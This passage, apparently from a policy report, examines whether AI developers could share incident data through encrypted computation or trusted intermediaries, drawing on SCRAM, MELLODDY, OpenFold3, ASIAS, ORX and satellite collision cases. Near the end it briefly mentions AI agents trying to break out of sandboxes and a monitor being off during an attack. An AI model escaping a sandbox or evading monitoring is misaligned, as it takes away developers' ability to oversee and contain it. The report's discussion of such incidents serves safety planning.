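SCRAM reached about 80 participants, but they were local governments. *Municipal cyber risk modeling using cryptographic computing to inform cyber policymaking* (Baral, Reynolds and colleagues, 2024) used data from 83 municipalities. Weitzner's MIT lecture *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters* (2024) gives the number as 84 and dates the survey to June 2022. The average municipality had 0.016 incidents a year, or just over one a year across all of them, at an average cost of $157,688. The results suggested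 that staff training and incident response were weak areas. Towns do not compete for customers, so one town loses little if another learns about its weaknesses.

Reynolds and colleagues studied 25 firms in a single industry, all members of an information sharing and analysis organisation, through which companies exchange warnings about cyberattacks. They have not named the organisation because the results are sensitive. The 25 firms had a combined revenue of $23 billion, slightly less than the average revenue of a single participant in 2020.

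The questionnaire was much shorter this time. It asked firms to rate how fully they had implemented each of 22 measures against ransomware, taken from two White House documents. Firms also reported every incident between January 2021 and June 2023 that cost more than $5,000, and blamed each on up to five failed measures. The researchers divided each loss equally among the measures blamed for it.

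Only three of the 25 firms reported any incidents. They had four between them, which cost $580,000:

| Measure that failed | Losses attributed to it |
|---|---|
| Evaluating employees' skills | $325,000 |
| Regular training | $90,000 |
| Testing backups | $75,000 |
| Storing backups offline | $75,000 |
| Multifactor authentication | $15,000 |

Four incidents among 25 firms in two and a half years amount to 0.064 per firm per year. At an average cost of $145,000 per incident, the expected annual loss is $9,280 per firm. This is trivial for firms with average revenue of about $920 million, and it surprised the participants, who had expected much larger losses.

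Each firm also received a spreadsheet into which it could enter its own ratings in private. The spreadsheet multiplies the group's average risk by what the researchers call the Defense Gap Index,

G = exp(−4.796x),

where x is the firm's distance from the group's average security, with more weight on the measures that had caused losses. An average firm has x = 0 and G = 1. For a firm 35% below the average, the expected annual loss rises to $49,723, and for one 35% above it, the loss falls to $1,732. This is a good arrangement for competitors, because a firm can find out that it is lagging without anyone else knowing.

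However, the formula looks more precise than the data allow. The researchers fitted the curve to three points: the group average, a loss of $450,000 at 30% below average security, and a loss of $50,000 at 15% above it. They chose the security levels for the two losses themselves, assuming that weaker security leads to larger losses. They could not tell from the encrypted totals whether the three firms with incidents had weak or strong security. The curve also fits the largest loss poorly, giving about $611,000 instead of $450,000.

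A multiparty computation could in principle calculate the correlation between firms' security and their losses without revealing either. Reynolds and colleagues preferred this method, but the tools for it were still in development. Only three firms had losses, so the correlation would have meant little anyway.

The researchers also could not clean the data in the usual way. They saw two incidents at one firm only as a single range of losses, and they could not tell how many incidents belonged in each band. Someone with access to the records could have called the firm to find out. For one of their models, the researchers instead estimated the counts using proportions from other sectors.

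Reynolds and colleagues acknowledge that their modelling involves "a bit of art", that the firms reported their own figures, that a single sector has few incidents, and that companies willing to spend time on such a study probably have better security than most. Several participants used this last point to explain the low losses. Under-reporting would also have produced low reported losses, and the computation could not distinguish between the two explanations. Reynolds and colleagues therefore limit their findings to leading firms in the sector, and argue that a little real data is better than none. That is fair for a first benchmark, but a company should be wary of basing a security budget on it.

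It is unclear whether SCRAM still runs. The latest public evidence of activity is Weitzner's lecture and Magrefty's thesis, both from May 2024. The MIT Technology Licensing Office lists the invention, but a listing does not show that anyone uses it. The published studies describe three different groups (the six large firms, the municipalities and the 25 firms), and there is no public sign that any of them ran a second computation. The lack of any known repeat is a worrying precedent for a pool meant to track incidents over time.

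### Pay in Boston, accounts in Estonia, sugar beets in Denmark

Volgushev and colleagues mention a gender pay gap calculation and a sugar-beet contract auction among the practical uses of multiparty computation. Both were repeated successfully, but neither closely resembles a pool of direct competitors.

The Boston Women's Workforce Council, a partnership between the mayor's office and local employers, asks organisations to sign a public pledge to close the pay gap between men and women. To measure the gap, it needed payroll data that employers were reluctant to share with anyone. Computer scientists at Boston University built a web page where a personnel officer can enter totals by job category, sex and race. The software masks each number with random values before it leaves the officer's computer, so neither the university nor the council sees any individual employer's figures.

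The council reported 69 employers in 2016, 114 in 2017 and more than 120 in 2019, and it repeated the exercise in 2021 and 2023. In the first report, women earned about 77 cents for every dollar that men earned. Many of these employers compete for staff, but they include hospitals, banks and universities, which compete with one another for little else. The pledge also gave them a reason to take part besides learning from the result, because they had publicly promised to contribute and the council could see who had done so.

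In Estonia the participants were closer to being rivals. The country's association of information technology and telecommunications companies wanted more recent financial benchmarks than its members' annual accounts provided. In 2011, 17 companies entered figures such as turnover, profit and number of employees into Sharemind, a multiparty computation system made by the Estonian company Cybernetica (Bogdanov, Talviste and Willemson, 2012, *Deploying secure multi-party computation for financial data analysis*). Three member companies ran the servers, and the system sorted each indicator separately before publishing it, so that nobody could connect one company's profit with its turnover.

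A company could benchmark itself against the others by finding its own place in each list. The lists gave every company's exact figure without its name, but a reader could often guess which company had the largest turnover. The members could accept this because much of the information would appear in their public accounts within months. AI developers publish no such accounts of their incidents. The association planned to collect the figures twice a year, but it is unclear how long it continued.

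The growers in the Danish auction did not want Danisco, which bought their beets, to run it. Danisco was the only sugar producer in Denmark, and it bought from several thousand growers under contracts that they could trade among themselves. In 2008, after the European Union had cut its support for sugar, many growers wanted to buy or sell contracts. A grower's bid revealed how profitable the farm was, and Danisco could have used this in later negotiations. Hiring a consultancy to run the auction instead would have been expensive.

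*Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live* (Bogetoft et al., 2009) describes the solution. About 1,200 growers submitted encrypted bids stating how much they would buy or sell at each possible price. Danisco, the growers' association and the research team each ran one of three servers. Together the servers added up supply and demand at each price and found the price at which the two matched. The computation took about half an hour, and the growers traded contracts for about 25,000 tonnes of beets.

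The auction ran again in later years, and members of the team founded a company, Partisia, to sell the technology. Growers who wanted to trade had to bid, and it was in their interest to bid honestly. The auction produced a contract, so nobody had to be persuaded that the result would be useful.

### Ten drug companies and their successors

Drug companies are clearly rivals, and they have pooled far more data than any of these groups. In the MELLODDY project, ten of them, including AstraZeneca, Bayer and GSK, jointly trained models that predict how chemical compounds behave. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) describes the platform, which drew on decades of laboratory results. The project was part of the Innovative Medicines Initiative, a partnership between the European Union and the drug industry, and also included universities, technology companies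 and start-ups.

They used federated learning, in which the data stay where they are and the model travels:

1. Every company receives a copy of the same model.
2. It trains the copy on its own data and records how the model's internal numbers change.
3. It sends these changes, not the data, to a coordinator.
4. The coordinator combines the changes from all the companies and sends out an improved model, and the cycle starts again.

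Federated learning does not itself encrypt a company's changes to the model, and those changes can reveal something about the data behind them. MELLODDY therefore combined the changes under a cryptographic protocol that disclosed only the total, as in the worked sum with three firms.

*Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that the companies could not disclose even which of their compounds resembled a partner's, because this would have shown what each was working on. This made testing harder, since a model looks better than it is if its test contains near-copies of compounds it has trained on, and the partners could not compare their collections to remove them. They needed a rule for dividing compounds into training and test sets that each company could apply alone and that would still put similar compounds in the same set.

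The joint model learned from more than 2.6 billion measurements of over 21 million compounds in 40,000 laboratory tests. All ten partners' models improved, but only modestly, according to the review *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*. The joint model typically closed 4% of the gap between a company's own model and a perfect score when predicting categories, such as active or inactive, and 2% when predicting quantities. A company whose own model scored 0.70 out of 1 would thus have reached about 0.71. The range of compounds for which the models could make confident predictions grew more, by a median of 12%.

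These gains are small for so much data. A drug company may still find them worthwhile, because it screens enormous numbers of compounds and late failures in development are very expensive. According to the review, federated learning does not remove differences in terminology or in how companies design their tests. AI developers' incident records would have the same problem, with only dozens or hundreds of entries instead of billions.

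MELLODDY ended with its funding, but its approach remained in use. In March 2025 AbbVie and Johnson & Johnson agreed to train OpenFold3 on their confidential data (Apheris, *AlQuraishi lab's OpenFold3 to Be Fine-Tuned with Pharma Industry Data*, 2025). OpenFold3, a model from Columbia University, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and the molecules attached to them. The AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network organises the collaboration, and Apheris, a Berlin company, supplies the federated software. Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda joined in October (*AISB Network Expands Federated OpenFold3 Initiative with Three New Pharma Contributors*, 2025). Once the setup was complete, the joint training took less than ten weeks (Apheris, *A new operational standard for industrial federation*).

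The five companies used 20,167 private structures. On 1,056 structures held back for testing, the share of high-quality predictions of how molecules fit together rose from 35.6% to 52.1%. The share of drug-like molecules placed correctly rose from 28.9% to 46.8%, which Apheris says is better than any public model. These gains look much larger than MELLODDY's, but the baselines probably differ. MELLODDY compared the joint model with what each company could do alone, while the lower OpenFold3 figures appear to come from the public model before any private training. A single company with enough data of its own might therefore have achieved part of the improvement. Apheris also sells the software, so it has an incentive to present the results favorably.

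The companies' later decision to commit more data is more persuasive. By September 2026, AbbVie, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson had seen the results of the first project and signed up for a second, AISB Bind. AstraZeneca, which had taken part in MELLODDY, also joined. The project will predict how strongly small molecules bind to their targets, and the four partners are contributing structures, measurements of binding strength and results from large-scale screening.

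Other ventures have kept a central organiser. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* reports that Eli Lilly lets outside companies use its models through a platform called TuneLab if they let Lilly train the models on their data by federated learning. Each company benefits as soon as it joins, regardless of how many others do. The same article describes FAITE (Federated AI for Therapeutic Engineering), a pilot in which Amgen and four other companies tested the method on biological drugs such as antibodies. Federated learning kept the five companies' main data in-house, but they still wanted a neutral party to handle other information. Faegre Drinker's *FAITE Assisted in Leveraging Federated Learning to Develop Predictive Models for Biologic Properties* (2026) says the law firm acted as an "independent, trusted broker" that collected information from the companies and gave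 them anonymised analyses.

### What the lasting arrangements had in common

| Case | Convener | Were the parties rivals? | What they pooled | Participants | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish auction, 2008 | Sugar producer, growers' association and researchers | Growers compete, but the main conflict was with the buyer | Bids for contracts | About 1,200 growers | Repeated in later years; led to a company |
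| Estonian benchmarking, 2011 | Trade association | Yes | Turnover, profit, staff numbers | 17 firms | Planned twice a year; duration unclear |
| Boston pay gap, from 2016 | City-backed council and a university | Mostly not | Pay by job, sex and race | 69 employers at first, later over 120 | Repeated through at least 2023 |
| MELLODDY, 2019–2022 | EU–industry research programme | Yes | Model changes learned from compound tests | 10 firms | Ended with its funding; similar consortia followed |
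| SCRAM pilot, 2020 | MIT | Unknown, as the firms are unnamed | Security measures, incidents, losses | 6 firms | Later rounds with other groups |
| SCRAM municipal study, 2022 | MIT | No | The same | 83 or 84 municipalities | No known second round |
| SCRAM industry study, 2023 | MIT and an industry sharing body | Same sector | The same | 25 firms | No known second round |
| OpenFold3, 2025–2026 | AISB Network and Apheris | Yes | Model changes learned from protein structures | 5 firms | Three of the five joined a second project |

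Neither the strength of the cryptography nor the number of participants explains which of these projects lasted. SCRAM protected data during the computation at least as strictly as the Boston project did, since nothing in SCRAM could be decrypted without every participant. The OpenFold3 group was smaller than the SCRAM pilot.

The usefulness of the output is a better explanation. Danish growers received a contract, and drug companies received a model they could use the next day. SCRAM's participants received a benchmark, which a security chief can show to the board but changes nothing by itself. Boston's employers kept returning although they also received only a statistic, but they had made a public promise and a city-backed council reminded them of it.

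It also helped when an organisation needed the result again. The Boston council has to report on progress, and the Danish growers' association had members who wanted to trade every year. SCRAM was convened by researchers, with pilot funding from the Hewlett Foundation and an MIT industry programme, and researchers tend to move on once they have shown that something works. Frontier developers are better placed because the Frontier Model Forum already exists and could run a yearly computation.

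AI developers' data would be harder to pool. Payrolls, company accounts and laboratory results exist before anyone proposes to pool them, and they are reasonably comparable from one firm to the next. SCRAM's firms had to reconstruct the cost and causes of each attack. Developers would have to do the same for each AI incident, after agreeing on what to count.

With only eight cases, these explanations are hard to separate. SCRAM's rounds may have stopped because the grants ran out. Still, the drug companies' experience suggests that rivals are more willing to build a tool together than to compile statistics about themselves. The equivalent for AI developers might be a jointly trained monitor that recognises agents trying to break out of a sandbox. Each developer would train the monitor on its own transcripts, share only the resulting changes to the monitor, and get a finished version it could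 use.

Such a monitor would have problems that a chemistry model does not. The transcripts contain much of what developers most want to hide, and a model trained on them can memorise passages. A monitor also helps only when it is running, and OpenAI's monitors were off during the attack on Hugging Face.

### Missing failures and embarrassing data

The published cases almost certainly make encrypted pooling look more successful than it has been, because researchers write papers about computations that took place. If a trade association proposes a pool and its members' lawyers stop it, there is usually nothing to publish and nobody has a reason to announce it. The remark about firms that wanted to see SCRAM's results first is rare evidence about those that stayed out. It includes no numbers, so it is impossible to calculate what share of the invited firms agreed to take part, even for SCRAM,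 the best-documented case.

Most of the data in these cases were also valuable but did not show that their owners had done anything wrong. A drug company hides a compound's structure because a competitor could profit from it, and a beet grower hides a bid because the buyer could. Drug companies do hold data about harm, and they shared safety information from more than 10,000 studies in the European project eTRANSAFE, according to *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models Trained on Proprietary Data*. *Federated Learning in Computational Toxicology* describes an industry trial of federated learning on toxicity data. But discovering in a laboratory that a compound is poisonous is a normal part of developing drugs and does not imply wrongdoing. Even so, *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI and generative chemistry* notes that companies are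 often unwilling to share data on compounds that have failed.

Only the Boston and SCRAM computations clearly involved records that could embarrass the contributor. Boston's participants had volunteered for a campaign about the pay gap they were measuring, and an employer with a wide gap could point out that the whole city had one. SCRAM's records most resemble an AI developer's incident file, because they concern the firm's own failures and what those failures cost. Of 25 firms from one industry that could report such failures under encryption, 22 reported none.

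## Why organisations hesitate, and why many use a trusted intermediary

Case studies of finished computations leave out the organisations that never joined one. Researchers have mostly relied on interviews to find out what holds organisations back.

For *Exploring Design and Governance Challenges in the Development of Privacy-Preserving Computation* (2021), Agrawal, Binns and colleagues interviewed nine specialists in 2020: three cryptography researchers, three people from industry, two policy experts and a designer. All nine had worked on PET projects, so the sample leans towards people who believe in the technology.

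In *It is not (only) about privacy*, Agahari, Ofe and de Reuver (2022) asked 23 people who worked in or studied the car and transport industries whether MPC would change how firms share data through a marketplace. They began each interview by explaining MPC, so the answers are mostly predictions about an unfamiliar tool.

For *Lessons Learned*, Munilla Garrido, Liu and colleagues (2022) interviewed 19 data analysts and five data stewards, who control access to datasets. The interviewees worked at nine European and American companies that did not use differential privacy, but 15 of the 24 came from one corporation.

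These samples are too small to show how common each barrier is, and the interviews are four to six years old. The findings about lawyers, managers and messy data are probably less outdated than those about computing speed.

### Skills, explanations and legal doubts

Agrawal's interviewees described homomorphic encryption as brittle. It has many settings, and a small change to one can make a program much slower or less secure. Software libraries that hide these settings tend to run slowly, and those that expose them require experts. With RSA, an older and widely used encryption method, an engineer mainly chooses the key length.

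More recent work reports similar problems. *Privacy-Preserving Dataset Combination* (2025) presents an MPC system that hospitals can install with little knowledge of cryptography, but each hospital still needs technically trained staff, and every new algorithm requires new engineering. A literature review, *SoK* (2024), found that software developers often knew little about PETs and faced higher development costs when they used them.

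Researchers still disagree about whether encrypted computation is fast enough for practical use, though this hardly matters for incident counts. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) describes fully homomorphic encryption as far from practical for any task that takes more than a few milliseconds without encryption, while *A Pragmatic Comparison of Cryptographic Computation Technologies for Machine Learning* (2026) describes both it and MPC as fast enough.

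A frontier developer can afford the computing and hire the cryptographers, but it would find it harder to free the staff who investigate its incidents. One of Agrawal's researchers said that a successful project needs security engineers, mathematicians and subject experts in one room, all with the right incentives. For an incident pool, the subject experts are these investigators, and they are busiest when there is most to report.

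The guarantees are hard to explain, and money does not solve this. A data scientist at a large accounting firm told Agrawal and colleagues that starting with equations loses 99% of the audience. A cryptographer who demonstrates MPC with playing cards found that audiences enjoyed the demonstration, but doubted that they understood much afterwards. In this view, executives should not make decisions about encryption based on a two-minute story.

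Executives at AI companies are more technical than most executives, but their lawyers would also have to approve a pool. The lawyers' main concern would be what a competitor could work out from the results, and there is no simple answer to that for a small pool. Agahari and colleagues found that MPC reduces the need to trust other firms but creates a need to trust the technology. Since the attacks on secure enclaves in 2025 and 2026, a careful engineer could not simply assure a lawyer that the hardware is secure.

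Many firms were unsure how the law treats encrypted data. Earlier research reviewed by Agahari and colleagues found that regulators had not clearly explained how data protection law applies to MPC, although a later legal analysis concluded that companies could use it and comply with the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. Agrawal's policy experts even saw PETs as a way to resolve legal conflicts. Banks, for example, have to collect a lot of data to detect money laundering, while privacy law requires them to collect little. Privacy law would matter to AI developers mainly when they compare lists of banned users. For most other incident data, their doubts concern antitrust and liability, which cryptographers cannot settle.

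### Messy data and weak demand

A consultant who sold secure computation told Agrawal and colleagues that clients kept their data in custom systems and formats, and that securing the exchange did not solve this problem. Frontier developers would face the same problem because they have no common definition of an incident.

The analysts in Munilla Garrido's study wanted to see the raw data partly because they did not trust its quality. They looked for corrupted values and checked whether tables fitted together. They also often changed their questions as they went, and one called the work "an improvisation". Most could not imagine writing a complete analysis for data they had never seen, as MPC and enclaves require.

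They also had little tolerance for noise. When asked how much accuracy they would give up for differential privacy, they said on average that results should be about 98% accurate, and nobody accepted less than 95%. Some wanted exact figures for analyses of errors and product quality, which include incident analysis. In the earlier example with 15 incidents per firm, a cap of 50 and ε = 1, it would take about 236 firms to reduce the noise to 2% of the total.

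Most of the analysts nevertheless liked the idea of differentially private queries, because these might spare them paperwork. Those at large companies typically waited one to two weeks for access to a dataset, and the first request to another country could take nine months. Two AI developers might similarly use noisy figures to make a rough comparison, which could help them decide whether to begin the much slower negotiations over sharing full reports.

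Weak demand may be the most serious barrier. Agrawal and colleagues interviewed a designer who had seen little interest from industry until the designer's agency published an illustrated explanation of differential privacy. In the car industry, Agahari and colleagues found that MPC made a difference only if firms saw a benefit in sharing, were organisationally ready for it and regarded the data as non-sensitive. One view they recorded was that carmakers would share only generic data, and another was that MPC would not make them willing to share strategically important data. Some interviewees thought contracts were a better solution than technology.

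This counts against the argument that encryption removes the drawbacks of revealing data. Encryption adds little if firms use it only on data that are hardly secret. AI developers who felt the same way might pool counts of minor near misses and keep serious incidents to themselves. However, the carmakers were considering selling data to strangers, and a company might take more risks to prevent an accident than to earn a fee.

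The OECD's 2025 report on privacy-enhancing technologies and AI models says that balancing usefulness, efficiency and ease of use remains a challenge. It suggests that governments encourage adoption with guidance, supervised trials and research funding. Guidance might reassure a developer's lawyers, but the companies already have the money, and neither guidance nor funding would give them a reason to want the results.

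### A well-funded failure

Google had money, cryptographers and control of the world's most popular web browser when it tried to replace third-party cookies, the small files that let advertising companies recognise the same person on many websites. Under the Privacy Sandbox, which Google announced in 2019, the browser itself would process the sensitive data. For instance, it would infer a user's interests from recent browsing and tell advertisers only a few broad topics, occasionally including a random one. Another tool added noise to its reports on whether advertisements led to purchases.

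Google planned to remove third-party cookies from Chrome, which would have left advertisers little choice. The UK's competition authority objected that the plan was anticompetitive, and Fortune (2024) reported that Google postponed the removal several times before abandoning it in July 2024. Google said the change required "significant work by many participants", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. After the reversal, advertisers could avoid that work by continuing to use cookies.

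Grib, Verna and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox*, visited the 10,000 most popular websites every week from June 2025 to January 2026 and recorded which Sandbox tools the sites used. By early 2026, 265 organisations had completed Google's enrolment process for the restricted tools. Only 50 of them used any Sandbox tool in the first week of the study, and 41 in the last.

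In October 2025 Google announced that it would retire most of its Privacy Sandbox tools. *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* (Chavez, 2025) cited industry feedback about their expected value and "their low levels of adoption" as the reasons. The head of IAB Tech Lab, which sets technical standards for online advertising, said advertisers had shown little interest in the Sandbox as a replacement for cookies, according to EMARKETER's *Marketers relieved to see Google ditch Privacy Sandbox*.

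One tool, CHIPS, did spread; about half of the websites used it, and Google is keeping it. CHIPS stores a separate set of cookies for each site a person visits, so a company cannot follow the person from one site to the next. A web developer adopts it by adding a single attribute to a cookie.

The comparison with an incident pool is imperfect, because advertisers were supposed to do extra work and accept poorer data to give web users more privacy, whereas AI developers would get information they do not have now. But developers, like the advertisers, can carry on without the new technology, so an encrypted pool would have to improve on their present arrangements.

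### Airlines and banks

Several industries pool sensitive data by trusting someone to read them. The following three arrangements have all lasted for well over a decade.

| Pool | What members submit | Who can read it | What members receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASIAS (US aviation, 2007) | Flight data and safety reports | MITRE, a non-profit | Findings about hazards, and comparisons with the industry |
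| ORX (banks and insurers, 2002) | Losses from fraud, errors and failed systems | The organisation and its data custodian | Other members' losses, without names |
| Space Data Association (satellites, 2009) | Positions and planned manoeuvres | The contractor that runs its data centre | Warnings of close approaches |

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) with the industry, so airlines were working with the body that could penalise them. According to ASIAS's *About* page, the founders won the airlines' trust by guaranteeing that sensitive information would be used only to advance safety. Statutory protections support this promise, as does the choice of MITRE as the intermediary, because it runs research centres for the government and does not compete with any airline. ASIAS also says that a joint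 team from the aviation sector is responsible for safeguarding contributors' trust and checking that each analysis is relevant.

Airlines were the first to join the programme, which the FAA pays for. Business aircraft operators followed from about 2015, impressed by the airlines' results (Rosenkrans, 2015, *Peripheral Vision*). The NBAA (2017), the US trade association for business aviation, wrote that MITRE's position as a third party reassured operators who worried about privacy. NBAA's guide to safety data sharing also gives members a practical reason to join: many operators fly too little to recognise a risk from their own data.

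In April 2019 ASIAS had 47 airlines and 88 business aircraft operators (NBAA (2019)). Its website now lists 45 commercial airlines, 161 general aviation and on-demand carriers and 17 helicopter operators (ASIAS). In McCollum's *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, MITRE credits the programme with a dramatic improvement in safety. MITRE is hardly a neutral judge, and aircraft and training also improved over that period. The membership figures are better evidence, since nearly all the airlines stayed and the number of smaller operators grew.

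ASIAS accepts narrative reports as well as recorded flight data, so its analysts can read why a crew made a mistake. Narratives are the hardest material for encrypted pools to handle. Removing names and flight numbers often hides a report's source among 45 airlines, but similar edits might not hide it among six AI developers, because a description of an agent's tools or training could identify the company. An intermediary has the same difficulty with small groups as a cryptographic protocol, but it can show the company a draft and rewrite any passage that reveals too much.

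ORX, originally the Operational Riskdata eXchange Association, is the closest parallel to pooling AI incident data in one respect, because its records describe the members' own failures. About a dozen banks founded it in 2002. Members report each loss above €20,000 under common rules and receive the other members' records anonymised. In the early years the accounting firm PwC acted as custodian, so no bank had to send its loss data to a competitor.

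The Basel II rules of 2004 required a bank to take other banks' losses into account if it wanted to use its own model to calculate how much capital to hold against operational losses. Very large losses are rare, and few banks had suffered enough of them to estimate the risk alone. The rules also sorted losses into seven standard types, such as internal fraud and system failures, so banks had common terms for them.

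International regulators agreed in 2017 to replace these models with a standard formula. ORX still has more than 100 member banks and insurers, so the data must be useful for more than satisfying regulators. While the models were in use, under-reporting was risky because supervisors examined a bank's internal loss records before approving its model, a check that the firms in SCRAM's industry study did not face.

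Removing a bank's name from an ORX record does not hide its identity if the loss is large enough. Société Générale's €4.9 billion loss through a rogue trader in 2008, for example, would have been recognisable from its size alone. Banks accept this, perhaps because the press has usually reported such losses anyway.

### Satellites, an ideal case for encryption

In February 2009 a working American communications satellite, Iridium 33, collided with a disused Russian one, Cosmos 2251. Operators could get warnings based on radar and telescope observations, but the warnings were often too imprecise to distinguish a dangerous approach from a harmless one. An operator usually knows its own satellite's position much more precisely, and only the operator knows when it plans to move the satellite. Many operators considered this information confidential.

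For a typical close approach, the probability of a collision is roughly

P ≈ R² / (2σ²) × exp(−d² / (2σ²)),

where d is the distance at which the satellites should pass each other, R is the sum of their radii and σ is the combined uncertainty about their positions. The approximation assumes that R is much smaller than σ and that the uncertainty is the same in every direction.

Suppose two satellites with a combined radius of 10 metres are due to pass 500 metres apart. If σ is 400 metres, the probability of a collision is about 1 in 7,000. Many operators would move a satellite at that level of risk, which uses fuel and shortens its working life. If the operators combine their own data and reduce σ to 100 metres, while the expected distance stays at 500 metres, the probability falls to about 1 in 54 million and neither satellite needs to change course.

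Calculating the probability of a satellite collision would seem an ideal task for MPC. The formula is fixed, the inputs are numbers in standard formats, two parties are enough, and they can act on the answer. Researchers at the RAND Corporation proposed the idea in 2014. *Secure floating point arithmetic and private satellite collision analysis* (Kamm and Willemson, 2015) then reported carrying out the calculation on Sharemind, the system that Estonian technology companies had used to compare their accounts. The main difficulty was that MPC works most easily with whole numbers, while collision probabilities require exponentials and very small fractions.

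*High-Precision Secure Computation of Satellite Collision Probabilities* (Hemenway, Lu and colleagues, 2016) presents a protocol that two operators could run without a third party. It took a few minutes on an ordinary laptop.

No operator is publicly known to have used either protocol to protect a satellite. Agahari and colleagues list collision prevention as an example of MPC, citing Hemenway's work, but that work describes a prototype.

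By then the operators had another solution, the Space Data Association, which Inmarsat, Intelsat and SES had founded in 2009 even though they compete for customers. Members send their data to a contractor (originally the software company Analytical Graphics) that looks for close approaches and warns the operators involved. The contractor can read all the data, but contracts restrict what anyone may do with it.

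This is partly because the centre was running several years before the protocols appeared. The work also suits a central computer. Checking 300 satellites against one another means checking 44,850 pairs, which would take one laptop about three months at three minutes per pair. Rough public data could eliminate most of those pairs beforehand, so speed alone would not have ruled MPC out. But two operators who receive a warning still have to talk to decide which satellite will move. Hiding the data until then gains them little, especially as anyone with a good telescope can find a large satellite.

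The association has remained small, with a few dozen operators at most. Its three founders now belong to two companies, since Viasat bought Inmarsat in 2023 and SES bought Intelsat in 2025. SpaceX, which has by far the largest fleet, shares the predicted positions of its Starlink satellites with other operators through a US government website. SpaceX evidently cares more about avoiding collisions than about keeping those positions secret.

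### Would frontier developers need encryption?

One reading of these cases is that a good intermediary makes PETs unnecessary. Airlines, banks and satellite operators all had secrets, and contracts were enough for them to share data. The satellite operators stayed with a contractor even though cryptographers had solved their problem in theory. An intermediary can also do things that no protocol can, such as calling a company to ask why its figures look odd.

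Four frontier developers have taken a step in the same direction by trusting METR with highly sensitive material. But METR mainly evaluates companies and publishes its findings. A company might hesitate to report an embarrassing near miss to an organisation that might soon publish a report on that company. Airlines can accept MITRE's role in ASIAS more easily because they know it will use their reports only to study hazards.

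The other candidates also have weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum belongs to its members, and the Open Secure AI Alliance started without Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A new body could learn from ASIAS by keeping its analysts separate from anyone who regulates, rates or competes with the contributors. Setting it up would take negotiation and money, but no new technology.

However, PETs may matter where no intermediary has everyone's trust, as with American and Chinese developers. Neither side is likely to send raw incident reports to an organisation in the other's country, and a neutral organisation might be hard to find. They could still use MPC to check whether both had seen the same attack.

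However, deep distrust makes the rest of a pool harder to arrange, even as it makes encryption more attractive. Parties that cannot agree on an intermediary would still have to agree on definitions, software and a list of permitted questions. They would also have to believe each other's inputs, which no one could check. Military satellite operators are in a similar position. They have strong reasons not to send their data to a commercial contractor, but there is no public sign that they have used the collision protocols either.

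Companies are more likely to use encryption where they trust an intermediary but have reasons not to give it everything. For example, a list of banned accounts contains personal data, and a company may be unable to justify giving a third party all of it to find a few shared attackers. One of Agrawal's policy experts made this argument about national security, where British law requires any intrusion into people's privacy to be proportionate. Matching two databases without merging them is easier to justify because it exposes far fewer innocent people.

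An intermediary that stored every developer's unrepaired weaknesses would also be an attractive target for attackers, who would not be bound by a promise to use the data only for safety. *Secure Computation and Trustless Data Intermediaries in Data Spaces* (Fabianek, Krenn and colleagues, 2024) proposes intermediaries that organise a computation through MPC or homomorphic encryption but never see the data. It notes that potential users are often reluctant to use MPC because it is complex to deploy, and suggests offering it as a service. The members would still have to make sure that the computers' operators did not collude.

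For AI developers, a trusted intermediary could match accounts and known flaws under encryption and ask for a readable report only when two companies had the same problem. It would then hold a few reports at a time instead of a complete archive. This arrangement would miss any failure that the companies did not yet describe in the same terms. To find those failures, someone must be allowed to read the reports before anyone knows what they have in common.

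## Whether a firm gains by joining and by reporting truthfully

Even a perfect protocol or a universally trusted intermediary would depend on developers to submit reports. Encryption does not settle whether a firm gains by joining, or by entering true data once it has joined. Economists and computer scientists have mostly studied these questions with mathematical models. The models help to show what each conclusion depends on, but they cannot show how AI developers would behave.

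### Free riding on a rival's work

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, model two firms that each risk a security breach costing L. A firm that spends x on security also benefits from y, the part of its partner's spending whose results the partner shares. It chooses x to minimise its total expected cost,

P(x, y) × L + x,

where P is the probability of a breach, which falls as x or y rises.

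Suppose a dollar's worth of shared knowledge replaces a dollar of a firm's own security spending, and each of two firms would spend $10 million without sharing. If both share half of what they learn, each can spend $6.67 million, receive knowledge worth $3.33 million, and be as secure as before.

Suppose Firm A announces that it will stop sharing while Firm B continues. Firm B has to spend the full $10 million again. Firm A receives half of that, so it needs to spend only $5 million itself, $1.67 million less than when both shared. Firm B's costs are now $10 million whether it shares or not, so it has no reason to keep sharing. Gordon and colleagues conclude that if the firms can choose how much to share, the only equilibrium is that neither shares anything, although both would be better off if something bound them to share.

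This is a problem for the first premise of the case for encrypted pooling, which is that firms stay silent because disclosure harms them. In this model, disclosure does no direct harm, because rivals learn no secrets and no customers leave. Firm A withholds because it wants Firm B to keep doing the work, and encryption would not change that.

Sharing can also make a firm more or less secure. In one of the paper's examples, the chance of a breach is P = 1/((x + 1)(y + 1)), where x is the firm's own spending on security and y is the value of the knowledge it receives. If a breach would cost the firm L = 100, a firm alone would spend 9 and have a 10% chance of a breach. If it received knowledge worth 3, it would spend only 4, and the chance would fall to 5%. In another example, the firm cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56 and the chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. The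 firm still gains because it saves more than the increase in its expected loss, but outsiders who would be harmed by a breach do not gain. This matters for AI developers because their accidents can hurt people who are not their customers.

Free riding seems most likely with work that a developer has yet to do, such as testing its sandboxes or investigating a strange log entry. A firm that has already investigated an incident cannot recover what it spent by withholding the report, though it may save the expense of preparing the report for others. In an article in *Games and Economic Behavior*, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz study joint computations in which supplying an input is a burden, either because querying a database takes effort or because revealing a secret does harm. Encryption reduces the harm but not the effort.

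As a remedy, Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each member for the other members' actual losses, minus the losses expected if everyone shared fully and spent the ideal amount. Each firm then cares about its partners' breaches as much as its own. But the organisation running the scheme must know how spending affects the risk and be able to verify losses, which an encrypted pool hides from it.

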